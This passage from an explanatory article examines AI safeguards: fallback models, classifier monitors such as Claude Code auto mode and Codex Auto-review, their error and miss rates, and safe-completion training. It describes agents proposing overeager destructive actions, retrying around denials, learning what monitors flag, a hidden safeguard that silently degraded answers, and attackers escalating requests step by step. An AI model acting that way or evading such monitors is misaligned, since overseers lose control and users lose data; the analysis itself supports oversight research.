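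| September 1 | Fable 5.1: new cybersecurity classifier and permission to find vulnerabilities | Looser by rule, and probably better | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session | No critical-severity jailbreak in company and outside tests |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | Probably better | 55% fewer blocked requests in early tests | A statement that the safeguards are as strong as before |

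In the three later rows, the evidence that users lose less work is more precise than the evidence that the monitor still catches what it should. The research on the earlier classifiers was more informative because it reported both refusal rates and successful attacks for each design.

These percentages also have different bases, so multiplying them would not give Fable's overall reduction in flags. The August figure covers biology fallbacks across Anthropic's products, the September figure covers cybersecurity interventions in one product, and the November figure covers blocked requests in early tests.

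Customer complaints clearly played some part in the Fable 5.1 changes, which Anthropic presents as a response to feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests among different developers' models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. The fallback made each block less disruptive, but it didn't stop heavy users from looking for alternatives. However, Anthropic had promised from the start to narrow its safeguards, so the later changes don't show that customers forced it to accept a weaker monitor than it wanted.

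Anthropic has extended this arrangement to its Opus models. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 passes dual-use biology requests to Opus 5, and both models pass higher-risk cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 has no biology fallback because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to serious harm. When a new model is capable enough to need a monitor, the previous model can serve as its fallback.

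### A safeguard that users couldn't see

For its first two days, Fable 5 treated requests for help building frontier language models very differently from other requests. The system could make Fable 5's answers worse without telling the user.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* describes this first version, although it appeared in November, months after Anthropic had dropped the version. The safeguard covered work such as designing specialised chips and building the systems that train a model across many computers. Anthropic said it could lower the quality of an answer by changing the model's instructions, shifting its internal activations with a *steering vector* (a set of numbers added while the model runs), or applying a small amount of extra training. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.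 In June, *Behold Mythos!*, another article in The Batch, also reported that Fable 5 degraded its answers on building cutting-edge AI.

Anthropic did this to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company argues in the system card that enforcing this rule with classifiers avoids helping the developers most willing to break it. It also acknowledges that it is unsure how severe the risk from faster AI development is.

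Critics objected to the secrecy. An engineer whose harmless request set off the safeguard would get poor code and no way to know that Anthropic had caused it. They might spend days looking for their own mistake, or conclude that the model was bad at the task. They wouldn't know to report a false positive, so Anthropic would lose one of the main ways it finds errors in its classifiers. Once customers know that a developer sometimes degrades a model's answers in secret, they have reason to suspect that its ordinary failures are deliberate too.

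On June 11 Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to an Opus model and recorded the change in the system card. The restriction on frontier AI development stayed, but users now knew when it applied and which model had answered.

Keeping a safeguard hidden has one advantage for a developer, because a visible notice shows people trying to get around a monitor exactly when it has fired. But secrecy also hurts honest users, who can't correct or avoid a fault they don't know about. With a fallback, they at least get a weaker model's best attempt. The hidden safeguard gave them deliberately poor work that looked like a normal answer, and they might have finished the task sooner with a plain refusal.

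Even a visible switch is easy to miss. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded fallbacks in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested. Someone running an agent overnight could easily judge Fable by work Opus had done.

OpenAI had a similar problem with its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having high cybersecurity capability. Automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion" of traffic, but gave no percentage. Rerouting began before all versions of Codex could notify users, although API logs showed which model had answered. The checks also applied mostly to whole accounts, so a developer whose security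 work looked suspicious could lose GPT-5.3-Codex for unrelated tasks until they joined the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Individuals joined by verifying their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team. OpenAI planned to check single requests instead in most cases, which would reduce the harmless work lost to each flag.

### Access without the fallback

Vetted customers can avoid the fallback through Anthropic's two *trusted access* programmes, which work like the exemptions from the earlier classifiers. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives approved organisations Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research. The Cyber Verification Program offered Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic said in September that the program would soon include Mythos-class models. By November, organisations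 in both fields could apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

These programmes help specialists only after Anthropic has accepted their applications. In September, only a set of organisations in the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. A student, a small foreign laboratory or a hobbyist who looks for security flaws may have equally legitimate work but no quick way to prove it.

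Anthropic also sells some of the stronger model's results without giving customers access to the model itself. Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1, scans a company's code and suggests fixes for people to review. The customer gets a list of vulnerabilities but can't ask Mythos to do anything else, so Anthropic needs to control only one narrow use.

As with the earlier exemptions, the model's own refusals matter more once the block is gone. Anthropic trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests as a separate layer of defence, but the number of fallbacks doesn't measure how well that training worked.

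The fallback can make the system less aligned than the stronger model alone. paddo cites a finding from Anthropic's system card for the 5.1 models that Mythos 5.1 by itself did slightly better on alignment than Fable 5.1 did with its fallbacks. The weaker models sometimes comply with requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. The classifier correctly flags these bad requests, but the system then passes them to a model more willing to comply. The design limits harm because the weaker model's answer is less dangerous, but a refusal from Mythos 5.1 would have been safer still.

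## Refusing one action and letting the agent continue: Claude Code and Codex

When a flag sends a request to a weaker model, that model may take over the rest of the conversation. Coding agents allow a smaller repair, in which the monitor refuses a single action and the same model looks for another way to finish the task. This arrangement is called *auto mode* in Anthropic's Claude Code and *Auto-review* in both OpenAI's Codex and the AI code editor Cursor.

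These monitors mostly deal with misbehaviour, so there is nearly always legitimate work to save. They also replaced people who approved each step, and the companies' main argument for them is that people were doing that job badly.

### From a blocked command to another attempt

According to Anthropic's March 2026 account, auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review, because users can inspect the edits through version control. A classifier checks each shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), web request and change outside the project before it runs.

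The classifier has two stages, like the later Constitutional Classifiers. The first gives a yes-or-no answer in a single token, with instructions to lean toward blocking. If the first stage flags the action, the second reasons through the same material before deciding.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. Anthropic removes the explanations so the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision, and the tool output because it may contain planted instructions. The classifier judges whether the user authorised the particular action. For example, it treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to make changes.

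When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives a denial in place of the command's output, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from inside the company. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and auto mode blocked Claude when it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A narrower role would have been enough, so the task could have continued after the refusal.

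In March, the denial included the classifier's reason. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, the agent in most sessions now gets only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" and has to work out what was wrong.

Codex normally works in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment where it can edit files in chosen folders and run local commands but can't reach the network. A second Codex agent reviews any request to act outside the sandbox. This reviewer sees more than Anthropic's does, including tool output and the main agent's visible messages, and it can look things up with read-only commands. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, when the reviewer denies a request, the main agent receives the reviewer's rationale and an instruction to continue only with a "materially safer alternative" or else stop and ask the user.

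*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of how this worked inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times. Ending the task at every denial would have stopped work up to seven times instead of three.

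The snapshot doesn't show how many of the seven denials were mistakes. It also doesn't show how good the four safer routes were, though Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials.

Cursor's classifier also returns an explanation to the agent. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats lead to at least one interruption. Cursor's 4% and the roughly 1% in OpenAI's snapshot don't show which monitor is stricter, because both figures combine correct and mistaken blocks and each product sends different kinds of action to review.

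### What a false block costs

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as one command) by its employees' agents. The full classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls, compared with 8.5% for the first stage alone. The company also collected 52 real overeager actions. The full classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine, while the first stage alone missed 6.6%. With so few examples, the full classifier's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

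A false-positive rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but a long session gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake. If errors are independent and the false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of at least one false block in *n* reviewed calls is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For 200 calls this comes to 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. For 1,000 calls it is 98%.

If the first false block ended a session, about 55 out of 100 sessions of 200 harmless calls each would end early, after about 87 calls on average, and about 31% of the planned work would never run. The real loss could be larger, because a half-finished database migration may be worse than one that never started. If the agent instead retries after each false block, the same 100 sessions contain about 80 false blocks and need about 80 extra calls, which adds 0.4% to the work. Anthropic makes the same argument, writing that a false positive "costs a single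 retry."

Letting the agent continue after a refused action matters most when nobody is watching. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) quotes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. The agent had worked until 5 a.m. If a false block had ended the run at 11 p.m., six of those seven hours would have been lost.

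Some false blocks are harder to recover from. If a user asks the agent to upload a file to a particular server and the classifier wrongly blocks that server, the agent has no safer way to do what the user asked. This is one reason not to rely on the cautious first stage alone. It misses fewer harmful actions, but it would wrongly block about 17 calls in a session of 200, and some of those would have no good alternative.

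False blocks probably aren't independent either. By default, the classifier trusts only the project's folder and the remote repositories configured for it, so a team that stores its files elsewhere may hit the same false block repeatedly while another team hits none. Such clustering would bring the share of affected sessions below 55% but increase the number of false blocks in each affected session. At Gusto, a software company, a team found a denial in roughly 10% of session transcripts, according to Vorwerck. That could reflect clustering, but a false-block rate of 0.4% would give the same figure without clustering if each session had 26 reviewed calls, and some of Gusto's denials were presumably correct.

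### When another attempt lets bad work through

A retry also gives the agent another chance to do harm. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is bad, *r* the share of bad attempts that the monitor catches, and *f* the false-positive rate. If the developer discards the task at the first flag, the chance that a bad action goes through is

p(1 − r)

Now suppose the agent keeps trying until something passes, and each attempt is independent of the last. The chance becomes

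p(1 − r) / (1 − pr − (1 − p)f)

The denominator is the chance that any one attempt passes, which is one minus the chance of a correct flag, *pr*, and the chance of a false one, *(1 − p)f*. Dividing by it adds up the risk over every possible number of retries.

The table uses Anthropic's figures, *r* = 0.83 and *f* = 0.004. Its middle column allows three attempts and then gives up.

| Chance that an attempt is bad | Bad action goes through: discard at first flag | Bad action goes through: three attempts | Bad action goes through: retry until one passes | Task done acceptably: discard at first flag | Task done acceptably: retry until one passes |
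|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.170% | 0.172% | 0.172% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 89.6% | 98.1% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 13.5% | 14.6% | 49.8% | 85.4% |
| 90% | 15.3% | 35.3% | 60.6% | 10.0% | 39.4% |
| 100% | 17.0% | 42.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Retrying does much more good than harm when a model rarely misbehaves. In the first row, it saves about 1,200 of every 100,000 tasks and lets through about two more bad actions. When the model proposes a bad action 50% of the time, retrying raises the rate of bad actions from 8.5% to 14.6%. In the last row, the model always proposes a bad action, and the monitor only delays the harm because it misses 17% of them and one eventually gets through.

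Retrying lets more tasks through than discarding does, but the same proportion of them are bad. At 50%, discarding lets 58.3 tasks in 100 through, and 8.5 of those are bad, which is again 14.6%. If the user would give a discarded task to the same agent again the next day, discarding protects them less than the table suggests. But when one bad action can destroy a database, the total number of bad tasks matters more than the proportion.

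Two models with the same average chance of a bad attempt can also differ in how persistent they are. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of attempting something bad on every task. A second model always attempts the bad action on 1% of tasks and never does on the rest. The monitor flags both equally often on first attempts, and discarding flagged work lets bad actions through on 0.17% of tasks in both cases. With unlimited retries, that figure barely changes for the first model but rises to 1% for the second, nearly six times as high.

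A disposition works much more like the second model. The situation that prompted the bad action is still there on the next attempt, so the agent is likely to propose something similar. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, a monitor blocked one agent's attempt at a destructive operation seven times.

However, the formula treats each attempt as a new chance for the monitor to miss, whereas a perfectly consistent monitor would keep blocking a command it had blocked once. Real classifiers are less consistent. Gomes and McPeak ran the same test cases repeatedly. If the classifier allowed a case six times and blocked it four, they usually took this as a sign that the policy or prompt was unclear, and tightened it.

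Feedback also breaks the independence assumption, because an agent that is told why the monitor stopped it behaves differently afterwards. It may become more careful, which lowers *p*. It may also learn what the monitor flags and produce bad work that looks better, which lowers *r*. In an invented example, half of first attempts are bad and the agent gets one retry. If nothing changes between the attempts, 12.0% of tasks end in a bad action. If only 5% of second attempts are bad, the figure falls to 8.9%. If half of second attempts are still bad and the monitor catches only half of those, it rises to 18.9%.

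*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a refusal helped. A user asked an agent to update a database with the project's standard command, which would also have deleted three tables. The paper's monitor blocked the command and explained that the database would lose data and had no backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the update that the user needed.

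Trębacz and colleagues worry more about agents that try to get around a refusal. Developers optimise the main agent to complete the user's task, which pushes it to treat a boundary as an obstacle. OpenAI therefore keeps the reviewer separate and watches for attempts to game it. Anthropic's short, fixed refusal message may reduce this risk because the agent learns less about how to tailor its next attempt, but an honest agent also gets less help finding an acceptable alternative.

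### When the attempts have to stop

Both companies limit how often an agent can run into a denial:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Denials overall | 20 in a session | 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
| What happens at the limit | Auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user | Codex ends the turn and shows a warning |

Limiting attempts reduces risk most for the models that propose bad actions most often. Stopping after three attempts cuts the risk from 100% to 43% for a model that always proposes something bad, but only from 14.6% to 13.5% for one that does so half the time. Because any approved action resets the count of consecutive denials, the overall limits cover an agent whose denied actions are scattered among harmless ones.

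If false blocks were independent, the limits would rarely interrupt legitimate work. At a rate of 0.4%, three particular harmless calls in a row would all be falsely blocked about once in 16 million times. Three denials in a row therefore suggest a systematic cause. The agent may keep trying something it shouldn't do, or the monitor may keep blocking something legitimate. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. A person can generally tell the two cases apart, which is a good reason to hand over to the user at that point.

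Unattended runs have no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached a limit on denials. By September, it still blocked the action but let Claude keep working. This prevents a few mistaken blocks from ruining an overnight job. However, repeated denials also no longer stop an agent with a persistent bad disposition when nobody is watching, so its risk becomes closer to that in the "retry until one passes" column.

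Users can also correct a mistaken denial themselves. In Codex, they can approve one retry of a denied action, and the reviewer still checks the retry but can see that the user approved it. Claude Code lists recent denials, and the user can manually retry an action from that list. In both products the approval covers only that action, so the user doesn't have to loosen the monitor for later ones.

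### How constant prompts weakened human review

Before these classifiers, Claude Code and Codex asked a person to approve each risky step. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Better evidence that users approve out of habit is that they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans give people more to disagree with, but that may not explain such a large gap.

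Many users had also switched off part of the check. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approved some shell commands. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% with rules for language interpreters such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

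OpenAI saw the same pattern in its own staff's use of Codex. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with "python." Others switched to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox's restrictions, or approved commands without understanding them.

Bypassing limits how much any monitor can catch. If users bypass the monitor in a quarter of sessions and dangerous actions are spread evenly across sessions, a monitor that catches 89% of the dangerous actions it checks catches only about 67% of all dangerous actions. A less accurate monitor that everyone leaves on could catch more.

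Anthropic's most direct evidence on human review comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They used Claude Code in a test environment, and partway through each session the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that auto mode had allowed.

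Fatigue seems to explain part of this. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length.

The experiment probably underestimates careful developers, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if something went wrong. Their 17% is a poor result even for people who weren't tired. The dangerous commands were also deliberately clear, which may be why auto mode did better here than on the real overeager actions, where it caught 83%. Still, the gap of 75 percentage points is large enough that auto mode would likely still lead after allowing for these problems.

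Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June, but only those its safety pipeline had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to ordinary use, but a model graded them, and users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

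All of these companies are assessing their own products. Anthropic published the comparison with human reviewers when it announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans. Auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in recent versions, according to Anthropic's documentation. OpenAI used synthetic cases to measure how many bad actions its reviewer catches, and the reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager ones. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier caught 94.3% of synthetic attempts to send data out but 83% of real overeager actions. Anthropic's two sets cover different threats, so the gap doesn't prove that synthetic cases are easier, but it is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's figure.

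### Outside tests

Outside researchers have found auto mode less effective on difficult tasks. Wu and colleagues used 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, in which an ordinary request leads to harm if the agent carries it out naively. They compared the same agent with no approval step, under auto mode, and in Claude Code with their own monitor, Caper, in place of the built-in classifier.

| | No approval | Auto mode | Caper in Claude Code |
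|---|---|---|---|
| Task ends in harm | 19.7% | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| Task completed safely | 57.4% | 44.0% | 45.5% |
| Agent declines or asks before any harm | 9.1% | 18.3% | 20.7% |

Auto mode reduced harm by 4.9 points, but safe completions fell by 13.4 points, so letting the agent continue after a denial evidently didn't save all the work. Some of the loss may come from the test setup, because the agent without approval ran in a simpler program than Claude Code. Caper completed 48.6% of tasks safely in that program, about three points more than in Claude Code. The researchers also ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so the results don't describe the product as Anthropic ships it. Unlike most ordinary tasks, every SABER task contains a trap.

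Caper did better because its monitor had more information. The command "make clean" usually deletes temporary files, but in a badly written project it can delete the source code, and a monitor that sees only the command can't distinguish the two cases. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows the monitor what changed. If the monitor approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state.

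In a second benchmark, Wu and colleagues paired each dangerous task with a harmless twin that used the same command. Without the report of what changed, their monitor blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, it blocked 1.0%, and harm on the dangerous tasks fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. Like Anthropic's exchange classifier, adding the report improved the monitor and did not just change its threshold.

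More work survived when the check came before an action took effect. Caper reverses a single action before it takes effect and gives the agent a reason. YoloFS, another system in the comparison, also shows what a command changed, but it lets the command run first and leaves the agent to undo any damage. Agents finished 22.5% of the dangerous tasks safely under YoloFS, compared with 60.8% under Caper in the simpler program.

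Auto mode's other weakness is determining consent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the code's shared history.

Outside tests have concentrated on this problem. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode, used requests that were deliberately ambiguous about what the user had authorised. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), Claude Code's checker wrongly approved or wrongly blocked 32 of 76 actions. That rate is compatible with 0.4% false positives on everyday traffic, where few actions are hard to judge. The checkers in that study did better when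 told explicitly what the user had authorised. A user who names the branches to delete therefore probably helps the monitor as well as the agent.

### Pressure on the new monitor

This pressure applies to classifiers too. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that users frustrated by repeated false denials may disable a guardrail or grant broader permissions. A quiet retry relieves some of that frustration because many users never have to deal with the denial. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the earlier default.

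Anthropic has also removed some easy ways to weaken the check. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules that approve whole interpreters or all shell commands, because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier. In August the company stopped charging for the classifier's extra tokens on several plans, so subscribers on those plans no longer save money by turning it off.

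Users can still loosen the classifier. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* advises them to add exceptions when it repeatedly flags a routine action. After several blocks, Claude Code offers to draft a list of the user's trusted servers and storage, based partly on commands Claude ran in recent sessions. Some of this loosening is an improvement, because a classifier that knows which servers belong to the company can make fewer mistakes. But the user has to accept or reject the draft as a whole, and someone who approves permission prompts without reading them may accept the draft the same way.

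If a user writes their own list of blocked actions and leaves out the marker that includes the defaults, they lose the built-in rules in that list, including those against production deployments and overwriting shared history. Companies can guard against the most serious cases with "hard deny" rules, which neither exceptions nor a user's request can override.

OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox instead. If the reviewer keeps receiving harmless requests, users should allow the specific folder or command involved, since a broad rule can remove the boundary the reviewer is meant to guard. A narrow change reduces interruptions without making the reviewer more lenient about anything else.

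Some users still review their riskiest work by hand. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who checks each tool call manually when a session touches production systems. The engineer at Nuro does the same before Claude's code reviews go out to colleagues. Anthropic gives similar advice for high-stakes changes. People may also review better when they have less to review, since the testers' attention declined so much over 50 prompts.

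## Keeping the usable part of the work: safe completions and code review

Editing flagged work usually wastes less of it than refusing a coding agent's whole command. OpenAI uses edits in two ways. It trains its models to leave dangerous details out of an answer and still give the rest, an approach it calls *safe completion*. It also runs an automated reviewer that points out faults in code so the author can correct them.

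### Limiting the answer instead of refusing the question

OpenAI trained o3, a reasoning model that came before GPT-5, to either comply with a request or refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this fails on *dual-use* requests, which could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. They asked o3 for the electrical details needed to set off a small firework charge from a distance. o3 gave a full calculation and a parts list when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused in one sentence when the request asked for the same details more bluntly.

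A model with this kind of training would have fully answered a bomb-maker who phrased the question well, but refused a firework technician who phrased it badly. The developer faces the same trade-off as when setting a monitor's threshold. It can have the model refuse nearly all virology questions, for instance, or accept that the model will give some dangerous answers.

When given the engineering version, GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, declined to give currents, wire lengths or the chance of a misfire, and explained why. It then pointed to the safety standards for professional displays and to manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers and a circuit template with no numbers in it. As OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* points out, the person asking might be preparing a July 4th display or a school project. This answer gives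 the student some help, though less than o3's.

The method also needed a new written policy, based on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. Under the old policy, the model refused any request that came too close to seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Now it may describe in broad terms how car thieves commonly work, for example, but not give a usable procedure. Intent still decides the clearest cases. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would give to someone else.

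### How the reward works

OpenAI trains the behaviour in two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives each prompt together with the safety policy and responds with a direct answer, a safe completion or a refusal with alternatives. Another model discards the unsafe responses. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

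The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and the training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. Graders score each answer for helpfulness and for safety, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

A fully compliant answer gets a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a borderline one falls in between. An answer can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by explaining the refusal well and offering useful alternatives.

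The table applies the formula to the firework question, with invented scores.

| Possible answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculation and parts list | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| One-sentence refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Standards, data sheets and a blank circuit template | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus a rough range for one of the withheld values | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

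Because the formula multiplies the scores, an answer that does very badly on either one gets a total close to zero. If OpenAI added the scores instead, the full calculation would get 1.1, the same as the refusal, and a slightly more useful dangerous answer could score higher than the refusal.

The last row shows a weakness of multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while "strictly adhering" to the policy, but a small violation raises the product whenever it increases helpfulness by a larger proportion than it lowers safety. Here, adding the rough range raises the product as long as the safety score stays above 0.75 (0.6 divided by 0.8). The grader therefore has to lower the safety scores of borderline answers enough to cancel the gain in helpfulness.

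The same arithmetic suggests that rewarding good refusals also helps with safety, because the model then has much less to gain from a small violation. If the only safe option were the one-sentence refusal, worth 0.1, the rough range would earn more reward even with a safety score of 0.2.

### Results by type of request

Yuan and colleagues tested two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, both models resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differed in many other ways. The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, had each model answer every prompt four times, and used another model to grade the answers. They scored helpfulness from 1 to 4, counting only safe answers.

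| Type of request | Controlled pair: change in safety | Controlled pair: change in helpfulness | o3 to GPT-5 Thinking: change in safety | Severity of the unsafe answers that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Small gain | Better | Shifted from moderate toward low or negligible |
| Dual-use | Better | Small gain | 9 points better | Shifted from moderate toward low or negligible |
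| Malicious | About the same | More than 1 point higher | 10 points better | Fewer high-severity answers, more low-severity ones |

GPT-5 Thinking was also more helpful than o3 on all three types of request.

The largest gain in helpfulness is on malicious requests, where there should be the least legitimate work to save. Much of this is due to the scoring scale, which gives a flat refusal 1, an answer with safety information 2, and one with suitable alternatives 3. A model can therefore gain a point or two without giving a malicious user any of what they asked for. The smaller gains on benign and dual-use requests better indicate how much useful work the method recovers. However, the grader tended to label some dual-use requests as malicious, so part of the gain on malicious requests probably went to people with an innocent purpose.

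On malicious requests involving illicit behaviour, the controlled safe-completion model did slightly worse than the refusal model. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor. That would fit a reward that allows small violations, but one small difference is weak evidence.

People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy gave similar verdicts. For each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five reviewers compared answers from each pair of models. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time, and the refusal model's 30% of the time. For GPT-5 Thinking and o3, the safety figures were 90% and 85%, and the helpfulness figures were 56% and 32%. The helpfulness margin is almost the same in both pairs, so safe-completion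 training probably accounts for most of it. The safety margin is wider between GPT-5 Thinking and o3, which suggests that other improvements account for some of GPT-5's safety advantage.

### What a partial answer can still give away

In the firework example, GPT-5 withheld the numbers but said which properties to look up and where to find them. The calculation o3 had done was mostly simple circuit arithmetic, so someone with the data sheets and the blank template could probably redo it. That may be acceptable for fireworks, since manufacturers supply the figures anyway. Withholding only the numbers would be a poor safeguard in a field where the hard part is knowing what to look for.

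Biology is more likely to be such a field, so Yuan and colleagues tested it separately with 620 prompts. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was as safe as the refusal model and about half a point more helpful. The grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. If one in ten of GPT-5 Thinking's answers were unsafe, about 1.5% of all its answers would be moderately or highly harmful.

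Several acceptable answers can also add up to an unacceptable one. Yuan and colleagues describe attackers who start with a legitimate-sounding purpose and then push the model from general discussion toward quantities, tools and working code. Refusing at the start gives them less to build on. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to the same problem by keeping the refusal and steering the model to add an explanation and constructive alternatives, without providing any of the restricted content.

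For its riskiest subjects, OpenAI supplements partial answers with classifiers that can stop an answer while the model is writing it, much as Anthropic's do, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Safe completions therefore save part of the work only if the classifiers let the answer through. The cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. OpenAI expected this to inconvenience some harmless users, so it lets people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

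### Safe completions in later models

OpenAI introduced safe completions in the GPT-5 system card and still uses the term a year later. The GPT-5.6 card, from July 2026, reports its main content tests under "Disallowed Content" and counts answers that are not unsafe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has a section called "Safe Completions" and uses the "safe completion rate" as its main measure. It also applies the idea to agents by testing whether a model's actions, as well as its final reply, are safe.

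That rate doesn't show whether OpenAI still trains with the 2025 reward, because any answer that breaks no policy passes, including a one-sentence refusal. OpenAI also tests for needless refusals, which is better evidence that it still has the same goal. It reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 at handling harmful requests safely and at helping with legitimate ones, and that it adds fewer judgmental caveats. OpenAI also tests conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals what the user intends.

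OpenAI has also made the user part of the decision again, by training Astra so that it can apply a stricter refusal boundary to users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. With o3, people who asked the same dual-use question could get different amounts of help depending on how they worded it, and with Astra the amount may also depend on what OpenAI suspects about them.

### Sending code back for correction

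In code review, a programmer, or an agent working for one, submits a proposed change, and a reviewer comments on anything that looks wrong. The author can then correct the code, explain why it is right, or ignore the comment. The rest of the change stays in every case.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the automated reviewer that OpenAI built into Codex. Most earlier reviewers saw only the lines that had changed, perhaps with a little of the surrounding code. That approach is fast but misses problems elsewhere, such as in code that depends on the old behaviour. Codex's reviewer can search the whole repository and run the code. With the same access, a GPT-5 model found more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms. Training specifically for review improved its performance further.

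By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. It also checked every pull request at OpenAI, and many of the company's engineers ran it before sharing their code.

### Why the reviewer doesn't report everything it suspects

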